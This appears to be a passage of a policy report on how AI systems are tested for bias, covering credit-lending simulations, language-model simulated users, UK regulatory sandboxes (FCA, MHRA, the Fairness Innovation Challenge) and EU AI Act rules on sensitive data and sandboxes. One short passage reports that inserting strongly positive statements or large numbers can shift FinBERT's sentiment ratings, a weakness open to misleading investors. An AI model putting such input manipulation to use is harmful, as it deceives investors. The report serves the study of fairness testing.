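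A newer simulator is based on different assumptions and leads to a different conclusion. *Simulating Eutopia* (Palit, Das and colleagues, 2026) simulates 12,000 men and 12,000 women based on US income data. In the model, men start out wealthier, wealthier groups apply more, and each approval encourages others in the same group to apply.

Under these assumptions, the profit-maximising lender was about as harmful as the one that equalised true positive rates. The average wealth gap between men and women was 1,181 under the first lender and 1,087 under the second, a difference well within the variation between runs. The lender with equal true positive rates approved creditworthy male and female applicants at the same rate, but men eventually filed four times as many applications. The share of women receiving a loan in each period peaked at 5–7% and then fell to 1.8%. A test of approval rates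 would have missed this because it leaves out women who don't apply.

A third lender, penalised directly for the wealth gap, reduced it to 47 and kept about two-thirds of the maximum profit. This is weaker evidence for judging lenders by outcomes than it appears, because the simulator understates the risk of generous lending. Its borrowers gain wealth when they repay a loan and lose none when they default, so loans can't cause the harm that Liu and colleagues warned about.

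The two simulators also measure different things, approval gaps in one and wealth in the other, so applicants' behaviour may not explain the whole disagreement. Someone could test this by adding discouraged applicants to *FairSense*, or costly defaults to *Eutopia*, and rerunning the same comparison.

In a theoretical model of two neighbourhoods, predictive policing steadily amplified bias. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (2026) later used real crime data from Baltimore and found that the amplification could subside and then return as crime patterns changed. The amplification also varied between policing systems and was more common between neighbourhoods than between racial groups.

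### Language models as simulated people

The people in these simulations follow equations. Some researchers now have language models play them instead, which could allow less predictable reactions. In *Is AI Widening the Wage Gap?* (2026), simulated workers read a description of their situation and choose what to do in each round. In one description, some colleagues have lost their jobs and the worker is worried but not yet panicking. The researchers still build in many assumptions. They specify the worker's feelings in the prompt and decide that anyone who chooses to "upgrade" gains useful skills and higher pay.

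Most of this work simulates single conversations, not years of decisions. *PersonaChatBench* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) gave 20 chat assistants the same tasks with different simulated users, including clients seeking financial advice. The users differed in their needs and how they communicated, but not in race or sex. *PatientAgentBench* (2026) compared demographic groups in more than 12,000 conversations between simulated patients and health assistants. It found small disparities in a consistent direction, and switching to another model didn't fix them.

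A gap like this could come from the assistant or from the model simulating the patient. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) found that language models given a person's demographics overstate how strongly group membership predicts that person's answers. The models predicted individuals' answers no better than a table of each group's most common answer. If simulated patients from one group describe their symptoms in a stereotyped way, an assistant may treat them differently for reasons that would not apply to real patients.

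Tests with simulated people can also miss a bias. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) had real people and a language model ask the same customer service agent for help with 18 shopping tasks. They chose tasks on which the agent had succeeded half the time, on average, with simulated customers. It succeeded 50.6% of the time with real speakers of Standard American English, but only 39.4% with speakers of African American Vernacular English. The simulated average was almost exactly right for the first group but about 11 percentage points too high for the second. The predictions at each level of difficulty were less accurate, off by an average of 11.7 points for the first group and 20.3 for the second.

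Simulated customers may also be too patient. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 people and found the simulators too cooperative, which inflated agents' success rates. Chen (2026), in *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away*, used 2,790 real conversations between customers of a Chinese matchmaking service and an AI sales agent. A language model read each conversation up to a certain point and wrote the customer's next message. Real customers who never bought anything showed resistance in 25.1% of their messages, but their simulated versions did so in only 13.5%. Telling the model that it could lose interest didn't solve the problem, because it made the simulated versions of eventual buyers too reluctant.

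Loan applicants may behave differently from people looking for a match. But much of the harm in *Eutopia* comes from women giving up on applying, so simulating applicants with language models that rarely give up could make a harmful lender look fair.

### Checking a simulation against records

A simulation can be useful even if its people aren't very realistic. *Screen Before You Serve* (Alcobaça, Rossell and colleagues, 2026) describes how the Brazilian bank Nubank tests its customer support agents on simulated customers before release. Only 22% of simulated customers wrote 50 words or fewer, compared with 89% of real ones. Even so, the simulation correctly identified the best and worst of four versions that the bank had already released. In a live test, an agent developed with the simulation's help then resolved 4.9 percentage points more cases without human support than its predecessor.

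The correlation between simulated and real scores was 0.74. With only four versions, a correlation at least that strong in either direction would arise by chance about one time in four, so the live test is better evidence. Some of the researchers work for the company that makes the simulator. The comparison also pooled all customers, so it can't show whether the simulation works equally well for each group. A bank checking for bias would need to repeat it for each group.

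Lenders can check a long-term simulation in a similar way, by starting it with data from several years ago, applying the lending rules they used at the time, and comparing its predictions with what happened to approvals, defaults and repeat applications in each group. A period when the rules changed is especially useful because, as Palit and colleagues point out, ordinary credit datasets record behaviour under a single set of rules and so can't show how people would respond to another.

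A lender can also test one assumption at a time. In the example with two neighbourhoods, the important quantity is L − R, the difference between the effects of a loan and a refusal. The bank could compare people who scored just above 600 with people who scored just below. They were nearly identical when they applied, so a difference in their credit records a year later is good evidence of the loan's effect. This evidence is weaker for people far from the cut-off, and to collect it the bank would need to follow refused applicants through a credit bureau.

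When no suitable records exist, a simulation can still show which unknowns could change the conclusion. If the gap widens under every plausible assumption, the bank has good reason to change the design before launch. If the result depends on what refused applicants do, the bank knows to measure that in a live pilot. Simulations also show what would have happened to refused applicants under the model's assumptions. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) uses this information to compare lending algorithms that see only approved applicants' repayments with one that knows the true disparity.

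*FairSense* suggests that developers keep checking the assumptions after release. In the example, the South's approval rate after a year would still be 50% if refusals hurt people's scores, but 65% if refused applicants paid off their debts. A few hundred applications would be enough to tell these cases apart, although the bank would also have to rule out other causes, such as a general rise in incomes.

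## UK regulators' supervised tests in finance and health

A simulation can only assume how customers will react, so a lender eventually has to test its system on real ones. In Britain it can do this under the supervision of the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which runs one scheme for early development and another for systems close to launch. The medicines regulator, the MHRA, has a comparable scheme for medical AI. The government's Fairness Innovation Challenge paid four teams to look for bias, with help from the data protection and equality regulators. Of these programmes, only the Challenge was set up to address bias. In the FCA's schemes, whether a test covers bias depends largely on whether either the firm or the regulator lists it as a risk.

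### The FCA's two schemes

In the Supercharged Sandbox, firms still building their AI test it on synthetic and anonymised datasets from the FCA. AI Live Testing is a live pilot for firms ready to use a system on customers.

| | Supercharged Sandbox | AI Live Testing |
|---|---|---|
| Stage | Discovery and experiment | Working prototype, launch planned within months |
| Customers affected | None | Real customers |
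| Technical partners | NayaOne, NVIDIA and, for the second cohort, Anthropic | Advai, a London company that tests AI systems |
| First cohort | 22 firms from 132 applications, September 2025 to January 2026 | 7 firms, from October 2025 |
| Second cohort | 21 organisations from 199 applications, July to December 2026 | 8 firms, April to December 2026 |

The FCA chooses firms for the Supercharged Sandbox based on the idea's relevance, novelty and potential benefits, whether the testing plan is realistic, and whether the firm needs the sandbox. None of the criteria concerns bias. A place in the scheme doesn't mean the FCA has approved the product.

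The first Live Testing cohort included NatWest, Monzo and Santander. The FCA says many of its projects used AI to help people resolve debts, get financial advice or make complaints. For the second cohort, the FCA (2026) chose firms including Barclays, Experian and UBS, whose projects include explaining credit scores, checking customers' identities and detecting money laundering. None of the published examples involves deciding who gets a loan, but identity and money-laundering checks can also treat groups unequally. A wrong flag could delay someone's payment or lock them out of an account.

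### What Live Testing requires

The FCA's *AI Live Testing Revised Terms of Reference* require applicants to have already built a working prototype, identified its risks and done some testing. Applicants must also show how they would test the system on the market against clearly defined risks, and how principles of AI governance influenced the design. Uses outside financial services may be ineligible, so a bank probably couldn't enter the CV screener its recruiters use.

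Testing then has three phases:

1. **Discovery.** The firm and the FCA discuss what the system is for, how it works, who oversees it and what could go wrong.
2. **Framework validation.** They examine the firm's plans for testing and monitoring, and whether these address the risks from the first phase.
3. **Testing and evaluation.** The firm runs the system on the market and monitors it against the agreed risks and measures. It then evaluates the findings jointly with the FCA.

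The firm carries out the test itself. FCA specialists and Advai advise it, and the FCA may ask for the firm's monitoring data. The FCA can also give the firm individual guidance, waive or modify a rule, or end the firm's participation at any time. The FCA describes the scheme as exploratory, not as an audit or a certificate.

### Whether a live test would find bias

The word "bias" doesn't appear in the terms. A firm could still include bias among its risks. This matters most in the second phase, because the third phase measures only what the parties have agreed on.

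The FCA's research gives firms good reason to test for bias. Wiles (2024), in *FCA conducts literature review on bias in supervised machine learning*, summarises a review that found the main potential source of bias is data shaped by past decisions, historical exclusion and poor sampling. According to the law firm CMS, another FCA research note warns that seemingly unrelated information can closely track a demographic characteristic or a customer's vulnerability.

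Each Live Testing cohort runs for about six months, which may be too short to detect a modest gap between groups. Suppose a lender approves 65% of applicants from a minority and 70% of everyone else, and the minority makes up 4% of applications. To detect the gap with the usual 80% power, the lender needs about 18,500 applications, including about 740 from the minority. A high-street bank could probably collect that many in six months, but a start-up might not. Both would also need to know which applicants belong to the minority.

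The FCA's *Summary of Feedback Received on the Engagement Paper proposing AI Live Testing* (2025) covers 67 responses, 15 of them from regulated firms. Respondents said they lacked guidance on how to measure principles such as fairness. They asked whether a system needed 90% or 95% accuracy, and whether it had to beat the human process or only match it. Many firms buy their models from suppliers who may be unable or unwilling to disclose known biases in the training data. In a live test, a firm can still compare outcomes between groups without knowing how the model works, but it would find it harder to work out the cause of any difference.

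The FCA will publish its evaluation of Live Testing in the first quarter of 2027, having originally planned it for the end of 2026. Until then it will be hard to know how many firms compared outcomes between groups, whether live use exposed gaps that earlier tests had missed, or whether any firm changed or withdrew a system as a result. The evaluation may omit some of this, because the FCA has promised to seek approval before sharing confidential information.

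### The October 2026 paper

The FCA's *AI in financial services*, published on 19 October 2026, gives examples of good practice and areas for improvement drawn from the FCA's supervision, its discussions with industry and both testing schemes. It does not include final results from the second Live Testing cohort, which had not yet finished.

The paper focuses on the Consumer Duty and vulnerable customers, governance and accountability, and operational resilience, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins in LawFuel's *FCA Issues Guidance for Firms on Their Use of AI* (2026). The Consumer Duty requires firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers. A lender whose model works badly for one group could therefore breach this general duty, even though the FCA has decided against writing AI-specific rules.

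Parliament's Treasury Committee had asked for comprehensive, practical guidance by the end of 2026. BCLP lawyer David Rundle (2026) complains that the paper sheds little light on what the regulator expects. Latham & Watkins advises firms to compare each of their AI uses with the examples and be ready to show how they meet the FCA's expectations. For a firm worried about bias, that should mean keeping the results for each group and recording why it chose its fairness measure and what gap it would have considered too large.

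### The AI Airlock

The second phase of the MHRA's AI Airlock ran from April 2025 to May 2026 and produced seven case studies. Four relied on workshops, so at most three could have produced error rates for different groups of patients. Three case studies are a small base for conclusions about bias in medical AI.

The companies drafted the detailed case study reports themselves, and the MHRA notes that these are not its guidance or policy. An independent evaluation looked at how well the sandbox worked, which is different from checking each product's results. Anyone using a company's report as evidence about bias should find out who chose the patient groups and when, because a developer that chooses them after seeing the results can leave out the group for which its product did worst.

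The Airlock's virtual environment seems best suited to a bias test because it uses stored records, so a developer can draw equal numbers from each group instead of waiting for suitable patients to arrive. A large hospital archive may well contain the hundreds of patients per group needed to compare detection rates. Clinicians in a workshop could suggest which groups to examine.

### The Fairness Innovation Challenge

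The UK's technology department, DSIT, launched the Challenge in 2023 with the funding agency Innovate UK. The Challenge gave over £465,000 to four projects, which finished in March 2025. These were Coefficient's CV experiment, King's College London's work on predicting cardiac arrest, and projects at the Open University and the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national centre for data science and AI.

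The Open University examined its own system, OUAnalyse, which supports more than 200,000 students by making predictions about them and alerting their tutors. The team used equal opportunity, which requires the same true positive rate in each group, and statistical parity difference, which compares the rates at which groups are flagged. DSIT reports that the team found varying levels of gender and disability bias across the university's modules. Some of that variation could be noise, since a module with few disabled students gives only a rough estimate.

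The two measures can conflict. If disabled students are more likely to struggle than others, a system that flags both groups at the same rate, and whose flags are correct equally often, will find a smaller share of those who need help among disabled students than among others. When a flag leads to help, equal opportunity seems the more important measure.

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection law, was one of two regulators that worked with the teams. It stressed that compliance begins when developers design a system, not when they write the privacy notice. Using special-category data, such as ethnicity or health, requires an extra legal justification, but the ICO said this shouldn't deter developers from using such data if it is essential to their purpose. It also discussed giving tutors and administrators at the Open University access to different parts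 of a student's record, which can make students more confident about sharing sensitive details.

The Equality and Human Rights Commission (EHRC) first asked what problem each system was meant to solve and whether only AI could solve it. The answers affect whether an organisation can justify using sensitive data. Amsterdam's Participation Council had objected to Smart Check on much the same grounds.

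### FinBERT on invented and real text

The Turing team tested FinBERT, a language model that rates the sentiment of financial text. Investors use such ratings to help decide where to invest, so a model that rates news about poorer countries too negatively could steer money away from those countries.

First, the team had a language model write thousands of financial statements about particular countries, with the sources of bias made explicit. This gave it control over what FinBERT read. It then used real news, in which any bias would be implicit. It divided the countries into Global North and Global South and compared the two groups on three measures:

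- **Demographic parity:** whether FinBERT gives favourable ratings to the same share of texts from each group.
- **Equal opportunity:** whether it recognises the same share of the truly favourable texts.
- **Equalised odds:** whether its false positive rates match as well.

Demographic parity can be measured without knowing the correct answers, but on real news even a perfect model would fail it if more of the news about the North was truly favourable. The other two measures avoid this problem, but only if someone has labelled the texts correctly.

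FinBERT showed no significant disparity between North and South, though it performed inconsistently on the real news. The team also found that adding a strongly positive statement or large numbers could change the rating. DSIT treats this as a weakness that someone could exploit to mislead investors.

The currency a company reports in might also cause bias. A profit of $10 million is well over 100 billion Indonesian rupiah, so companies in some countries routinely report much larger numbers than companies elsewhere. A comparison of the Global North and South could miss this, because Japan and South Korea also have currencies with large denominations and would normally count as North. A paired test could check for this bias by giving FinBERT the same statement with the same value in different currencies.

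The team also built a tool called FAID, which helps developers record fairness risks and share them with colleagues.

### When a correction can break equality law

DSIT warns that some ways of correcting bias, including the reweighting that Amsterdam used, might count as positive discrimination.

Britain's Equality Act 2010 prohibits two main kinds of discrimination. Indirect discrimination means applying the same rule to everyone when it puts one group at a particular disadvantage. An organisation can defend such a rule by showing it is a proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim. Direct discrimination means treating someone less favourably because of a protected characteristic, such as race or sex, and the organisation generally can't justify it this way unless the characteristic is age. A biased model will often discriminate indirectly, and a developer who corrects it by treating the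 groups differently may discriminate directly.

Suppose a lender approves applicants who score at least 600 and finds that its model underrates women. If it lowers the threshold for women to 580, it will refuse a man who scores 590 and approve a woman with the same score. The lender could argue that she is more creditworthy than her score suggests, but the man can still say that it refused him because of his sex.

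Reweighting is harder to classify. The finished model applies the same rule to everyone, but the developers used sex to set the weights in order to change the results for women and men. DSIT's wording is cautious, and neither view is certain to win in court.

The Act allows some positive action. For example, an employer can choose a candidate from an underrepresented group over someone equally qualified if this is a proportionate way to address the group's disadvantage, but it can't have a policy of always doing so. The Act also allows organisations to treat disabled people more favourably than people who aren't disabled. Neither rule gives a lender general permission to adjust scores by race or sex until the approval rates match.

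Developers run less legal risk if they correct the error itself. They can fix wrong labels, collect more data on a group that the training data barely covers, or add information the model lacked, as King's College London did with blood tests. These changes should make the model more accurate for the group, though they may not close the whole gap. Corrections can also harm people outside the groups they target, as Wiles notes from the FCA's review and as happened to parents after Amsterdam's reweighting.

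### Testing without demographic data

Most of these tests require knowing which group each person belongs to. Organisations often lack this information, and DSIT lists public trust, legal compliance and poor data quality among the obstacles to obtaining it. It suggests synthetic data, proxies and data intermediaries as workarounds, though each can produce wrong answers in different ways.

Synthetic data can mean invented inputs, such as Coefficient's CVs. These need no real person's details, but they show only how the model responds to what the tester invented. Synthetic data can also mean artificial customers generated by a program that has learned patterns from real records. If those records lack ethnicity, the program can't learn how ethnicity relates to default, so someone has to assume the relationship.

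Generating artificial customers can make an estimate look more precise without adding information about real ones. Suppose a bank has 200 real customers from a minority, of whom 20 defaulted. The 95% confidence interval for the group's default rate is about 6% to 14%. If a program trained on these records generated 10,000 artificial customers with the same default rate, the interval calculated from them would shrink to about 9.4% to 10.6%. Bias tests in the Supercharged Sandbox, where firms may rely on synthetic data, are therefore better at showing whether a firm's testing method works than at showing how its real customers would fare.

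**Proxies** are details that suggest group membership, such as a surname or postcode. If a share a of the people labelled as minority really belong to it, and so do a share b of the people labelled as majority, then

$$\text{measured gap} = (a - b) \times \text{true gap}$$

This holds if the labelling errors are unrelated to how the system treats people. With a at 70% and b at 5%, a true gap of 10 percentage points would appear as 6.5. Because the gap looks smaller, the tester needs about 2.4 times as many people to detect it.

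If a proxy's errors are related to treatment, it can instead exaggerate the gap. Members of an ethnic minority who live in neighbourhoods where it is concentrated may be poorer than those who live elsewhere. A test that infers ethnicity from postcode would then count some of the effect of poverty as an effect of ethnicity.

**Intermediaries** are trusted organisations that hold the demographic data, match it to a firm's decisions and return only totals. Lighthouse Reports got its figures from Amsterdam in a similar form. Even with accurate data, the result can be wrong if some people don't agree to share their details or the intermediary can't find their records.

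Suppose a bank refuses 20% of group A and 30% of group B, with 1,000 applicants in each. Only a quarter of those refused in group B agree to share their ethnicity, perhaps because they no longer trust the bank, while half of all other applicants agree. The intermediary sees 100 refusals among 500 people in group A, or 20%, and 75 among 425 in group B, or about 18%, so group B appears to do slightly better. Asking for the data before the decision would prevent much of this error, because people wouldn't yet know whether the bank had refused them.

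A firm can check a workaround by collecting real demographic data from a small random sample and comparing the results. The sample may be too small to measure bias by itself, but it can show how often a proxy is wrong. The EU's AI Act takes a more direct approach by providing a specific legal basis for using sensitive data.

### Are sandboxes good experiments?

Mark Walport modelled regulatory sandboxes on clinical trials. In a good trial, researchers decide in advance what they will measure, assign patients to treatments at random, keep a control group, and publish the result even if the treatment fails. A critic could fairly say that sandboxes have gained prestige from the comparison without adopting most of these methods.

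In Live Testing, firms and the FCA agree on the risks and measures before testing begins. The terms don't require a control group, and an FCA panel chooses the participants rather than selecting them at random. The panel wants cohorts that broadly represent financial markets and include both small and large firms, but it also considers how innovative the idea is and admits only firms whose systems are fairly mature. A firm that suspects its system discriminates also has an obvious reason not to apply to its own regulator.

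Even if all 15 tests in the two Live Testing cohorts found no bias, the results would therefore prove little about the wider market. If the 15 systems were a random sample and the tests never missed a bias, then at 95% confidence, as many as 18% of similar systems could still be biased. The participants are not a random sample, so the true figure could be higher.

DSIT notes that all four projects in the Fairness Innovation Challenge found some bias, and takes this as a sign of how pervasive bias is. But the teams had applied for money to look for bias, so they probably chose systems in which they expected to find it. DSIT's claim is also hard to reconcile with the FinBERT result, which showed no significant disparity between the two groups of countries.

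Supporters of sandboxes reasonably reply that finding a problem doesn't require a random sample. Amsterdam's pilot covered one system in one city, and it still showed that a correction tested on old applications can fail on new ones. Respondents to the FCA's consultation similarly said that a model can behave very differently in use than it did in earlier tests. Many firms would launch their systems anyway, and it is better for someone outside the firm to be watching when they do. The criticism is therefore much stronger against citing a sandbox test that found no bias as proof of fairness than against using sandboxes to find faults.

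How well supervised tests find faults depends on what firms are willing to reveal. Respondents wanted Live Testing kept separate from the FCA's ordinary supervision. That would probably make firms more candid, since few would volunteer evidence of discrimination to an official who might penalise them for it. But customers also need protection if a firm finds a serious gap in outcomes between groups and continues the test. A sensible compromise would be for the firm and the FCA to agree, during framework validation, how large a gap would require the firm to pause the test.

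The FCA could also make its schemes better experiments. The Supercharged Sandbox had 199 applications for its second cohort, so the FCA could select participants at random from the firms that met its criteria, then compare them with the eligible firms that were not selected. With only about 20 places, though, the comparison would detect only very large effects.

Randomising customers within a firm would be more informative. A lender could send half its applicants through the new system and half through the old process to see whether the new system widened or narrowed the gap between groups. Detecting a 5-point change in the gap would take about 74,000 applications, compared with about 18,500 to detect a 5-point gap in the earlier example, because the lender has to estimate two gaps, each from half the data.

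## The European Union's AI Act and its regulatory sandboxes

In Britain, a supervised test covers bias only if the firm or the regulator lists it as a risk. The EU's AI Act will require the makers of certain systems to look for bias, and sets rules for how they test. The Act dates from 2024, but the EU changed parts of it with the Digital Omnibus on AI, officially *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026). The changes took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the main duties for many high-risk systems had been due to start.

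Suppose a start-up is building a tool that scores CVs, and a supermarket chain wants to use it to decide whom to interview. The Act calls the start-up the provider, because it develops and sells the tool, and the chain the deployer, because it uses it. The Act treats systems that filter or evaluate job applicants as high-risk. A system that does only a narrow procedural or preparatory task can fall outside this category, but not if it profiles people. Scoring applicants on their work history almost certainly counts as profiling.

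### When the rules apply

| Date | What starts |
|---|---|
| 27 July 2026 | Wider permission to use sensitive data to find and correct bias |
| 2 August 2026 | Rules on testing in real-world conditions |
| 2 August 2027 | Deadline for each member state to have a sandbox running |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as hiring tools |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk systems built into products, such as medical devices |

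The EU postponed the duties because neither the technical standards nor many of the national authorities were ready.

The high-risk duties won't apply to tools already on sale before 2 December 2027 unless their design later changes significantly. If the start-up launches before then, it can keep selling the same version to new customers. This exception ends on 2 August 2030 for systems intended for public authorities, but it has no end date for private employers. The supermarket's hiring tool might therefore never have to meet the rules on bias, even though an identical tool at a town hall eventually would.

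Few hiring tools stay unchanged for long. A start-up that replaces the language model behind its scores has arguably changed the design significantly, though the Omnibus doesn't settle this.

### What the provider has to examine

Article 10 of the Act covers the data used to train, validate and test a system. According to the law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up consolidated text, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the provider must examine these data for biases that could endanger health or safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination. It must also take appropriate measures to detect, prevent and mitigate these biases.

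The provider also has to consider how people labelled the data and what the data are supposed to measure. If the start-up trains its tool on the chain's past hiring decisions, it has to ask whether "was hired" is a good stand-in for "would do the job well". If managers preferred young applicants, the labels will reflect that preference.

The Act places special emphasis on data in which a system's outputs influence its later inputs. That would happen here if the start-up retrained the tool on people the chain had hired because of the tool's scores. A provider that takes the wording seriously therefore has a good reason to run a simulation as well as a replay test.

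The data must also be "sufficiently representative" and suit the place and setting in which the system will be used. CVs from software engineers, for example, would be a poor basis for testing a supermarket's tool. Even representative data can include too few people from a minority to reliably detect bias against them. If a minority makes up 5% of applicants, a perfectly representative set of 4,000 CVs contains 200 from that minority. If the tool shortlists 20% of everyone else, a test on this set would reliably detect a gap only if the minority's rate were about 13% or lower. To detect smaller gaps, the start-up would need to collect extra CVs from the minority or a much larger set overall.

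Article 9 also requires providers to test a high-risk system before it goes on the market, against measures and thresholds they have defined in advance. This makes it harder to calculate several fairness measures and report only the most flattering. The Act doesn't specify the measure or the threshold, so the start-up could choose equal shortlisting rates or equal true positive rates, and allow a gap of 2 percentage points or 10, as long as it can argue that its choice is appropriate for hiring.

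Harmonised standards, which are technical documents written by European standards bodies, are supposed to narrow this choice. A provider that follows one is presumed to comply with the requirements it covers. The Omnibus cites their delay as a reason for the postponement, and *The AI Assessment Sandbox Configurator* (Buscemi, Castignani and colleagues, 2026) reports that the final versions were still not available in October 2026. Until the standard on bias is final, providers have no agreed European limit on how large a gap can be.

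A start-up that builds its tool on someone else's language model can't examine the model's training data. Article 25 requires it to have a written agreement with the model's supplier covering the information and technical access it needs to comply. The Omnibus made breaches of this article punishable by fines. In experiments by Karvonen and Marks, the most effective correction for racial bias required access to the model's internals, so the start-up's ability to fix a bias, as well as to find one, could depend on the agreement.

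### Permission to use sensitive data

Comparing shortlisting rates by ethnicity or disability requires special-category data, which EU data protection law forbids organisations to process unless an exception applies, such as the one in the new Article 4a. Sex, age and nationality aren't in this category, so the start-up can compare men and women under the ordinary rules.

The original Act had a similar exception in Article 10(5), but only for providers of high-risk systems. It was due to take effect in August 2026, and the Omnibus deleted it days earlier, so nobody ever used it. Article 4a keeps the permission for those providers and extends it to three more groups:

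- deployers of high-risk systems, such as the supermarket chain
- providers of other AI systems and models
- deployers of other AI systems and models

The European Union justified the extension by pointing out that bias can also come from how a deployer uses a system, and that systems outside the high-risk category can discriminate too. Its example was software that scores applications for public permits and licences. The three new groups may look for bias, but Article 4a doesn't require them to.

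The start-up also got the permission earlier than it would have under the old arrangement. It can already use Article 4a to prepare, whereas Article 10 will not apply to hiring tools until December 2027.

Everyone who relies on Article 4a must show that using the data is strictly necessary to find and correct bias that could affect health, safety or fundamental rights, or lead to illegal discrimination. They must also meet six conditions, which are almost word for word those of the old Article 10(5).

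| Condition | What it could mean for the hiring tool |
|---|---|
| Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, can't do the job effectively | The user explains why invented CVs aren't enough |
| Technical limits on reuse, and state-of-the-art security and privacy measures, including pseudonymisation | Ethnicity is stored under a code instead of a name, in a system that permits only the bias test |
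| Strict, documented controls on access | Two named analysts can open the file, and recruiters can't |
| No transmission to other parties, and no access for them | The chain can't send applicants' ethnicity to the start-up |
| Deletion once the bias is corrected or the retention period ends, whichever comes first | The file doesn't become a permanent register of applicants' ethnicity |
| A record of why the data were strictly necessary and other data would not do | A regulator can check the reasoning later |

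The first condition makes paired tests the natural place to start, since invented CVs involve no real person's ethnicity. But a paired test would miss bias that comes from other details, such as lower scores for qualifications from abroad, and only real applicants' data would show how large that effect is. This seems a strong argument that using that data is strictly necessary, and the start-up could strengthen it by running the paired test first.

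The extension to deployers matters because of the ban on sharing. Under the old rule, the start-up could have had permission to analyse ethnicity data but no lawful way to get them from the chain, which has the applicants. Now the chain can run the comparison itself and give the start-up only the totals, much as Amsterdam did for the journalists who analysed its welfare model. The ban also makes work harder for an outside auditor, who may have to write the test and let the chain run it.

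The deletion rule could cause trouble if organizations delete data too early. If Amsterdam had deleted its sensitive data as soon as the corrected model looked unbiased on old applications, it would have had to collect such data again to check the live pilot. A sensible reading is that a bias isn't corrected until a test on new applicants confirms the correction, but a company cautious about privacy might well delete the data earlier.

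Article 4a also does not require applicants to answer. If few people from a minority tell a supermarket their ethnicity, the test will have the same gaps as the British workarounds for missing demographic data.

### Entering a sandbox

The start-up could do all of this alone or apply to a national sandbox. Each member state must have at least one in operation by 2 August 2027, a year later than the Act first required. Countries can share a sandbox or join an existing one. The start-up may apply with the supermarket chain and should get an answer within three months. As a small company, it shouldn't normally have to pay. If a sandbox opens on the last permitted day and the decision takes the full three months, the start-up would get in only a month before its duties begin.

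Article 57, reproduced in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 57 AI Act AI regulatory sandboxes*, sets the rules for what happens next. The start-up and the authority agree on a sandbox plan for a limited period of development and testing before the tool goes on the market. The authority then guides and supervises the start-up to identify risks, particularly to fundamental rights, health and safety, and to see whether the measures against them work. Because CVs are personal data, the data protection authority must also be involved.

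Freedom from discrimination is a fundamental right in EU law, so it would be hard to justify a plan for a hiring tool that ignored bias. In that respect the Act is stronger than the terms of the FCA's Live Testing. But Article 57 does not prescribe a particular bias test or require results for each group. The aims it lists are legal certainty, sharing good practice, innovation, regulatory learning and faster access to the market. *AI regulatory sandboxes*, a guide from Germany's network regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, similarly lists innovation, legal certainty and learning. An authority could meet most of these aims through legal consultations.

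A good plan for the CV tool would therefore state which groups the start-up will compare, on which measure and with how many applicants, and what gap between groups would stop the test. If testing reveals a significant risk to fundamental rights, the start-up has to mitigate it. The authority can suspend or end the test if no effective mitigation is possible.

However, if the developer of a large general-purpose model builds its own hiring tool on that model, the European Commission's AI Office supervises the tool. The Omnibus allows the office to run a sandbox for such systems.

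### What the start-up takes away

At the end of the sandbox, the authority writes an exit report on the activities, results and lessons. The start-up can also ask for written proof of what it completed successfully. It can use both documents as evidence that it complies with the Act, and the authorities that police the market must take them "positively into account". The documents don't certify the tool, and an authority can still find later that it breaks the rules.

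The Act suggests that exit reports will speed up conformity assessment, the check a high-risk system must pass before sale. This would help a maker of medical devices more than the start-up. Among stand-alone systems, only biometric ones may need an outside body to assess them, so the start-up will assess its own hiring tool and won't have to wait for an outside assessor. The report will be useful to the start-up mainly if a regulator or a cautious customer asks questions.

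Outsiders may never see the exit report, which becomes public only if both the start-up and the authority agree. National authorities must publish annual reports, or summaries of them, on results, incidents and lessons, but the Act doesn't require error rates for each product. A body that enforces equality law can request documents about the tool through the market surveillance authority, the national regulator that checks products on sale. It can use this power to see bias results that the start-up would prefer to keep private, if somebody recorded them.

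### Fines and damages

If the start-up keeps to the plan and follows the authority's guidance in good faith, it can't be fined for breaking the AI Act in the sandbox. It is protected from fines under other laws only if the authority responsible for the law in question took an active part in the supervision and gave guidance on compliance. For example, if the data protection authority did not take part, the start-up could still face a data protection fine.

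This second protection may be worth far more to a small company. Most fines under the AI Act are capped at €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, and the lower figure applies to small companies, so a start-up with a turnover of €2 million risks at most €60,000 from such a fine. Data protection fines can reach €20 million or 4% of turnover, whichever is higher, although regulators have to keep them proportionate. Before relying on the sandbox, the start-up should make sure the plan specifies the data protection authority's role.

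None of this protects the start-up from claims for damages, so someone who loses a job interview because of a test in the sandbox can still sue under the ordinary rules. Providers that follow the plan are protected from fines, but the Act does not state clearly whether an employer taking part gets the same protection. The supermarket chain would want this clarified, since it is the one rejecting applicants.

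### Reusing old records

A replay test on the chain's past applications raises a further difficulty. Those applicants sent their CVs to get a job, not to help a start-up test software. Article 59 allows a company in a sandbox to reuse personal data collected for another purpose, but only for systems that serve a substantial public interest in certain areas:

- public safety and health
- the environment
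- sustainable energy
- transport and critical infrastructure
- public administration and services

A supermarket's hiring tool doesn't fit any of these, so the start-up needs another legal basis for using the old CVs. A system like Amsterdam's Smart Check would probably qualify, because it was meant to improve a public service.

Systems that qualify are tested under conditions very close to those of a technical sandbox. Personal data may be used only if it is necessary to meet the Act's requirements for high-risk systems and anonymised or synthetic data would be inadequate. The data stays in an isolated environment that only authorised people can access. The developer monitors for risks to the people concerned, logs the processing, and deletes the data when the project or the retention period ends. It also keeps a full description of the testing with the results, and the authority publishes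 a short summary of the project.

Under Article 59, the processing must not lead to decisions that affect the people whose data are used. The article therefore suits a replay test. It could also support a silent trial if the data were first collected for another purpose, but it could not support a live pilot. Had the Act existed, Amsterdam could have used Article 59 for its trial without consequences in 2022, but would have needed a different legal basis for its pilot in 2023.

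### Testing on real applicants

A sandbox may include tests in real-world conditions, on terms agreed between the authority and the start-up. Article 60 also allows such tests outside a sandbox. The start-up must then send a plan to the market surveillance authority for approval and register the test. If the authority doesn't reply within 30 days, the plan counts as approved, unless national law rules out approval by silence. An overworked authority could therefore let a test begin without checking how the test will measure bias.

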